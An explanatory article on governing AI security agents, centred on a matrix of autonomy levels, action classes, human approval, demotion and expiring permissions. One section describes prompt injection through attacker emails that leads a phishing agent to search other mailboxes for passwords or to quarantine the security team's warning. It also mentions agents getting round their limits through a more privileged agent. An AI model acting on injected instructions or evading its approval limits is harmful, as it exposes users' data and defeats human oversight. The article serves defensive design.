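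The closest evidence comes from a study of R2AI, a comparable tool also available in REMnux. In *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI*, Apvrille and Nakov (2025) found that AI clearly saved time in analyzing Linux malware, even counting the time spent sorting out its errors. The analysis was as good as or better than unaided work, but only with constant guidance from an experienced analyst.

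*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on security investigations, including malware analysis. The best model scored about 80% on medium-difficulty malware tasks that required tools, but no model got every question right in more than 8 of the 25 investigations. Small errors add up quickly over a long investigation. A model that is right 80% of the time will answer all five of five independent questions correctly only about a third of the time. Newer models probably do better, but an agent that makes 30 tool calls has many chances to go wrong.

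## How much authority to give security AI agents

An agent's mistake in a malware lab usually produces a wrong report or a damaged virtual machine, and an analyst can fix either. Security teams also want agents to act on the systems a company runs on, where a mistake can destroy an email or disconnect a computer someone is using. Zeltser published *Security Autonomy Matrix* on August 24, 2026, to help teams decide what agents may do. The guide begins with an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. The agent could permanently delete a legitimate message, so someone has to decide whether it may delete messages on its own.

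Zeltser argues that security leaders have little guidance for such decisions. He cites a SANS Institute survey in which 41% of organizations reported using generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that all 536 respondents worked for organizations that were using AI or planning to, so the figures don't describe organizations in general. The figures also include uses such as pasting a log into a chatbot, which is much less risky than letting an agent delete mail.

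About two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents also said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year. This result is more worrying for anyone about to let an agent act, because an agent with enough authority will carry out bad advice that a person could ignore.

### Levels of autonomy and kinds of action

The matrix is a table with one row for each security workflow in which the AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions: how independently the agent may act, who is accountable for it, which actions a person must approve or can reverse, what risk remains, and what will prompt a review. Zeltser adapted the autonomy levels from those used for self-driving cars.

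| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | A person does everything |
| L1 | Advisory | The AI recommends or drafts, and a person takes every action |
| L2 | Supervised | The AI acts, but only after a person approves each action |
| L3 | Conditional | The AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| L4 | Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person audits it afterward |

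An agent's authority increases most between L2 and L3, when it first acts without asking. Zeltser divides the agent's actions into five classes and sets a level for each, rather than giving the whole agent one level.

| Class | Example | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching logs or mailboxes | Nothing changes, but the agent may expose sensitive data |
| Write | Editing a ticket or disabling an account | The team can recover once somebody notices |
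| Send | Emailing a customer | Nobody can unsend the message |
| Spend | Committing money or cloud capacity | The agent may use up the budget before anyone looks |
| Delete | Purging mail or removing a firewall rule | The loss may be permanent |

Ken Huang explains in *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* that a single level per agent can't clearly distinguish an agent that may change things with approval from one that may only read but can do so without approval. With separate levels, the phishing agent can search mailboxes at L4 and still need a person's approval for every deletion.

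Write and Delete are the hardest classes to tell apart. An action is a Write if the agent can undo every change it made, in the same system and with the authority it already has. Otherwise, it is a Delete. Isolating a computer from the network is a Write because the agent can reconnect it. Quarantining a file is a Delete, even though it sounds milder, because the file can be restored only from a stored copy, which the security product erases after a set number of days.

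Zeltser has a good reason to ignore backups when classifying actions. If a backup could turn a Delete into a Write, any team could relabel a dangerous action by adding one, and the label would be wrong if the backup failed.

The test covers only the system the agent is acting on, though. Isolating the computer that prints a warehouse's shipping labels is a Write, but reconnecting it doesn't recover an afternoon of lost work. Zeltser recognizes this problem with permissions, where an agent can withdraw access it granted by mistake but can't undo what someone did with that access in the meantime. An action's class therefore doesn't settle whether the agent should act alone.

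### Where a person must approve

To decide how much authority to give an agent, Zeltser weighs blast radius and reversibility. Blast radius is how much damage a wrong action could do, from one user to the whole business. Reversibility is whether the team can undo the action fast enough to limit the damage. The agent may take reversible actions on its own, and a person approves those that the team can't undo in time.

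How much authority an agent should have over an action can depend on the workflow. Killing a process (a running program) is always a Delete because it destroys whatever the program held in memory. This hardly matters for a stuck web server, which usually restarts with its data intact. But if an attacker may have planted the program, its memory could hold the only copy of an encryption key that investigators need, so a person should decide whether to kill it.

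A team can also make an action safer and then let the agent do it more freely. If the phishing agent quarantines messages instead of erasing them, an administrator can restore any legitimate ones. The removal still counts as a Delete, but Zeltser would let the agent handle routine cases alone.

His fullest example is an agent that cleans up firewall rules, which control the connections a network allows. Companies add rules for projects and forget to remove them, and each leftover rule may give an attacker a way in. Every month, the agent looks for rules that have been unused for 90 days. It reads the rules at L4 and turns off the unused ones at L3, because someone can turn them back on. It permanently deletes rules at L2, so an engineer approves each deletion.

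The network security lead is accountable for the agent. The main remaining risk is that the agent turns off a rule some application needs, which is why every rule is turned off before it is deleted. If a cleanup causes an outage, the agent will need approval to turn off rules from then on. Two quarters with no outages or wrong deletions justify letting it delete rules at L3.

Zeltser invented the values in these examples, and two quarters may be too short. Suppose a rule serves only a year-end accounting job. The agent could turn the rule off in April, earn its promotion in October and delete it in November, and nobody would notice until the job failed in December.

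Triaging paid bug reports from outsiders uses more of the classes. The agent may label reports and close exact duplicates on its own (Write at L3), but a person approves its replies to researchers (Send at L2) and decides every payment (Spend at L1). A person also checks a sample of the closed reports each week. If the agent has wrongly closed a valid report, it goes back to asking for approval before closing any. Companies may have many more reports to sort as AI helps people find flaws faster.

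### Isolating infected computers

The isolation agent starts when a security tool detects a possible intrusion. At first it operates at L2, and an analyst approves each isolation. The incident response lead must approve isolating any server or more than five workstations. Each isolation alerts the on-call lead, and the help desk can reconnect a wrongly isolated machine within minutes.

After a quarter of accurate isolations, the manager of the security operations center may raise the agent to L3. The agent can then isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval, but only if the detection is high-confidence. It still needs approval to isolate servers or more than five workstations. The manager should return the agent to L2 if it makes two false isolations in a quarter.

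A clean quarter is stronger evidence if the agent acted often. If it made 20 isolations without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. After 100, that limit falls to about 3%. The demotion rule has a similar weakness because it counts mistakes regardless of the number of attempts. An agent that gets two of 200 isolations wrong loses its autonomy, while one that gets one of four wrong keeps it. A team using the matrix would do better to set a minimum number of isolations and judge the agent by its error rate.

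The record can also make the agent look more reliable than it is. At L2, an analyst rejects some of the agent's bad proposals, so the completed isolations also reflect the analyst's judgment. Zeltser asks teams to log what people blocked, and they should count those rejected proposals as the agent's mistakes.

Some security companies argue that approval is already too slow. Ontinue's *When Attacks Move in Seconds* calls for pre-approved authority because defenders can't stop machine-speed attacks if they have to debate and authorize each response. PwC's *A CISO and AppSec perspective* recommends standing authority for limited actions such as isolating a computer. The matrix largely meets this objection because at L3 people decide in advance, when they write the limits. But the agent has to earn L3, and until then the company depends on an analyst to approve the isolation before the intruder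 finishes.

Zeltser added a stricter rule after August. If the agent plans a chain of actions that would exceed its limits, it needs approval before taking the first step. With a limit of five workstations, an agent that finds six infected at once isolates none of them until a person approves, while one that finds them one at a time isolates five and then asks. This delays the response to some of the widest attacks, but it keeps the agent from causing an outage on its own if the six detections are a false alarm. A company that fears fast attacks more than outages could set the limit higher.

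Approval also helps only if the reviewer pays attention. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. People with that workload may approve whatever the agent proposes. Zeltser suggests five measures of whether the matrix is working, including overdue renewals and incidents traced to an agent's authority, but none tracks how carefully people review requests.

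### Why permission expires

A rule for taking autonomy away works only if somebody notices the agent's mistakes, so Zeltser also gives every row an expiration date. When the date passes, anything above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's recent record. This applies even to reading, so a person has to approve each search. Zeltser intends the inconvenience to make people renew promptly, but a forgotten renewal could leave the isolation agent waiting for approval during an attack.

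A significant change to the agent's model also reopens the decision, because the agent was granted its autonomy while using the old model. This is sensible but could be a lot of work, since AI companies release new models every few months and the isolation agent needs a full quarter to qualify for promotion. The accountable person may keep the agent at L3 after a change, but will have little evidence about how the new model behaves. Testing the new model on past incidents would provide some evidence sooner.

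### Agents that read untrusted email

The phishing agent has to read messages written by attackers, which exposes it to prompt injection, just as malware samples expose an analysis agent. Hidden instructions can trigger any action the agent can take on its own. In such workflows, Zeltser keeps actions at L2 or below if a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse. If a higher level is unavoidable, he limits which systems the agent can change, where it can connect or how much it can spend.

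The agent's read access needs limits too. A malicious email could get the agent to search other people's mailboxes for passwords, and at L3 or L4 nobody approves each search. In his opening example, Zeltser understates this risk by describing the agent as able to read every mailbox safely, but he later advises restricting it to the data its work requires. Requiring approval for outgoing messages also makes it harder for an attacker to get the data out.

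Quarantining a message can cause harm even if an administrator later restores it. For example, an attacker might persuade the agent to quarantine the security team's warning about the attack, and employees may type their passwords into the fake page before anyone restores the warning. In a short summary for the SANS Institute, Zeltser suggests reducing an agent's autonomy after it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. That is a reasonable response to occasional errors, but one successful attack could do its damage before the agent reaches that limit.

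### Enforcing the limits

A company that writes "Delete at L2" in a table still has to set up its software to hold each deletion for approval, because the table entry alone doesn't stop an agent from deleting anything. Zeltser concedes that few products can hold deletions while letting the agent's other actions proceed. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a level, he advises choosing a lower one that they can enforce.

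An agent that works in several workflows needs a separate identity and credentials for each. Otherwise, an agent allowed to delete records in one workflow could also delete them in another. It also must not get around its limits by asking another agent with more authority to act for it.

Many companies may lack the controls for this. Zeltser and Sounil Yu, who created a widely used framework for organizing security products, surveyed more than 300 security professionals and published the results in September 2026 as the AI Security Decisions Report. Three kinds of asset were the least likely to have dedicated controls:

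- the orchestration layer, which connects the model to tools and data
- runtime data, such as prompts, retrieved documents and the agent's memory
- agent identities, meaning the credentials an agent acts with

When asked what worried them most, respondents most often named runtime data and agent identities, both of which an agent needs to work. Fewer than half said the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions, and one in eight said their organization hadn't established who was. Every row of the matrix needs a named person, so some companies would have to decide who is accountable before filling it in.

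Respondents answered an open invitation, so they may be more interested in AI security than their peers. An asset without a dedicated control also isn't necessarily unprotected, because general security tools may cover it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *When the Bots Run the Incident Response* argues, however, that older controls can't monitor how agents operate.

### The case for deny-by-default

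Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, thinks the industry is relying on AI too much. In a July 2026 interview with the trade publication CRN (Alspach, 2026, *ThreatLocker CEO*), he called the idea of "fighting AI with AI" "complete garbage." He mainly argues that AI can observe behavior but can't determine intent. A backup program and a data thief's program both copy large numbers of files to another machine, and only their purposes differ.

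Jenkins prefers deny-by-default rules, which block everything that hasn't been approved, so there is no need to guess what an unknown program is for. His company, ThreatLocker, sells this kind of product, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He does accept that AI can help people investigate unusual activity much faster.

Judging intent is a problem for the isolation agent. If the detection tool wrongly flags a new backup program as data theft, the agent will disconnect the machine as quickly as in a real attack. Human analysts also have to infer intent from behavior, but they can ask the person who installed the program. In the SANS survey, only 30% of respondents were confident that AI could confirm a real threat without human involvement.

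The survey only partly supports Jenkins's view of what works. When respondents chose the three most effective defenses against AI-enabled threats, 37% included zero trust, which trusts no user or device automatically, and 23% included AI-specific controls. But the top choice, at 48%, was behavioral detection, which depends on the kind of judgment Jenkins distrusts. The survey also measured opinions, not how many attacks each defense stopped.

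In the earlier intrusion example, a deny-by-default rule protected the customer database but couldn't have kept the criminals out of the marketing account, because a company has to let its employees log in. It therefore still has to detect misuse of access it has approved.

Zeltser's approach is closer to Jenkins's than it seems from the slogan. Zeltser has long recommended closing off whatever a company doesn't need, and under the matrix an agent has only the permissions someone has granted it. The firewall agent even maintains the kind of rules Jenkins favors, by removing unused exceptions. Jenkins's objection is strongest against companies that buy AI detection instead of doing this basic work.

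### Earlier work and results so far

Zeltser credits a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues with the idea of setting the level of automation separately for different functions. He credits Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, with separating reading from writing. Expiring exceptions to security policy go back at least to US government guidance from 1999. Rob Fuller independently developed a similar table of small, reversible actions that an agent may take at machine speed. Zeltser claims the five action classes and the five-decision record as his own additions.

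He also credits Mohsin and colleagues, who had already adapted the self-driving levels to security operations. Their version includes a formula:

autonomy = 1 − (a × complexity + b × risk) × (1 − trust)

Complexity, risk and trust each run from 0 to 1, and a and b are weights. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and a task has medium complexity (0.5) and maximum risk (1). If trust is 0.2, autonomy is 0.4, so the AI mostly advises or waits for approval. If trust is 0.9, autonomy rises to about 0.93, which they classify as fully autonomous. If trust is 1, the agent gets full autonomy however risky the task is.

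Zeltser is more cautious. He would still require a person to approve any action that a team can't limit tightly or undo quickly, even if the agent has a good record. This seems wiser, because a long run of successes is weak evidence that an agent won't make a rare but disastrous mistake.

No organization appears to have published results from using the matrix. It would be early for such results, because an agent that started at L2 on the day the guide came out could not have completed its first clean quarter before late November 2026.
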